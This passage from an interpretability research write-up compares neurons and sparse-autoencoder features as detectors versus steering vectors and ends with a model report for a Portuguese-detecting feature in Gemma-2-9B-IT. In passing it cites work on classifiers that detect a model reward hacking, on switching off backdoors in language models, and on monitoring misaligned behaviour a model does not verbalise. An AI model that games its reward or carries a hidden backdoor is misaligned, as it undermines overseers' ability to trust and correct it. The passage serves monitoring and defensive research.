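The same distinction applies to neurons. Each neuron reads from the model's internal state and adds a fixed vector to it, scaled by the neuron's activation, so researchers can test it both as a detector and as a steering vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons both ways in models with public weights. They selected neurons using the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions, and estimates of what each neuron adds to the output. Unlike sparse autoencoders or trained classifiers, neurons need no further training.

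The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. Averaging the two tasks into a single score would hide this difference, which matters to anyone deciding whether to train a classifier.

The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description covers when it activates, but not which tokens it promotes, and doesn't mention John. Someone who searched those descriptions for a neuron that promotes "John" would miss it.

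Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A neuron can therefore be an understandable part of how the model recalls a fact, even if removing it alone doesn't change the answer. For mechanisms like this, ablating a group of neurons is more suitable than ablating a single one.

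### The best feature depends on the purpose

Tan and colleagues write that feature discovery is "ultimately validated" by the ability to steer the model. This is a reasonable standard for a steering tool, but a monitor only has to read the model's internal signals. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes classifiers that use these signals to detect when a model is gaining reward by cheating. Such a classifier can be useful even if adding its direction to the model has no effect.

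A monitor should be chosen by its missed cases and false alarms at a fixed threshold, measured on text like that it will be used on. AUROC alone can be misleading when the concept is rare. If one text in a thousand contains the concept, a monitor that catches 99% of those texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about ten false alarms for every correct one.

For Portuguese, feature 49607 looks like a better monitor than the stronger reference, 41424, which gave large false alarms in the agents' probes. On the evaluator's texts, any threshold between about 1.9 and 2.6 would separate Portuguese from the controls, but it would also flag the Galician passage from GPT-5.6 Sol's probes. If the monitored text may include Galician, the monitor needs either a higher threshold, which will miss some Portuguese, or more than one feature.

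Which real-estate feature is better depends on the use. Feature 84434 separated the evaluator's texts better than feature 17219, so it is the better candidate for a monitor, though it should first be tested on the advertisements for other products that led two agents to reject it. Feature 17219 is the better choice for steering because it had nearly the same effect and broke far fewer outputs.

Directions built for detection can fail as steering tools. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger, in 16 language models. A direction built from questions that earlier work had used to detect backdoors steered no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does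 to written answers, so anyone choosing a steering tool should test it on the kind of output they want.

A feature's connections to later parts of the model may be a better guide to steering than the inputs that activate it. In preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), these connections predicted which features would steer the model.

An explanation of a mechanism needs evidence that the model relies on the feature at its natural strength. For Portuguese, the stronger reference would be the better feature to investigate first, though it might still be a by-product, as feature 17491 probably was. A good explanation should also predict the feature's effect. Tigges and colleagues tested this by removing a neuron and then inserting the activations a language model had predicted from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the damage that could be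 reversed.

Some safety teams now treat monitoring and explanation as separate aims. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, separates detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words from finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. A classifier that detects such behaviour well can help find cases to investigate, but explaining them requires separate causal tests.

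### A model report for one feature

A useful report states the claim first, then gives each measurement separately and lists the tests nobody has run. For feature 49607, at layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B-IT in a dictionary of 131,072 features, the claim could be that the feature detects Portuguese text and can make the model write Portuguese.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Separation | AUROC of 1.000 on 8 Portuguese sentences and 12 controls, including one Spanish and one Italian sentence. In separate probes, it also fired on a Galician passage (4.19) and a list of Portuguese words (5.04). |
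| Strength | Average activation of 5.3 and mean rank of 643 on the Portuguese sentences, compared with 18.5 and 13 for feature 41424. |
| Coverage | Active on all 8 Portuguese sentences, with a minimum of 2.6. During the agent's search, it was among the 500 strongest features on nine of twelve Portuguese texts. |
| Steering | Average target relevance of 3.55 out of 4 on 20 English instructions, compared with 0 without steering and 0 with a random direction. |
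| Steering scale | 160, added at every token. This is 30 times the feature's average activation on Portuguese. |
| Side effects | Average rating of 3.53 out of 4 for following the instruction. The share of broken answers and the effect on unrelated tasks should also appear here. |
| Ablation | Not tested. Whether Gemma relies on this feature to read or write Portuguese is unknown. |
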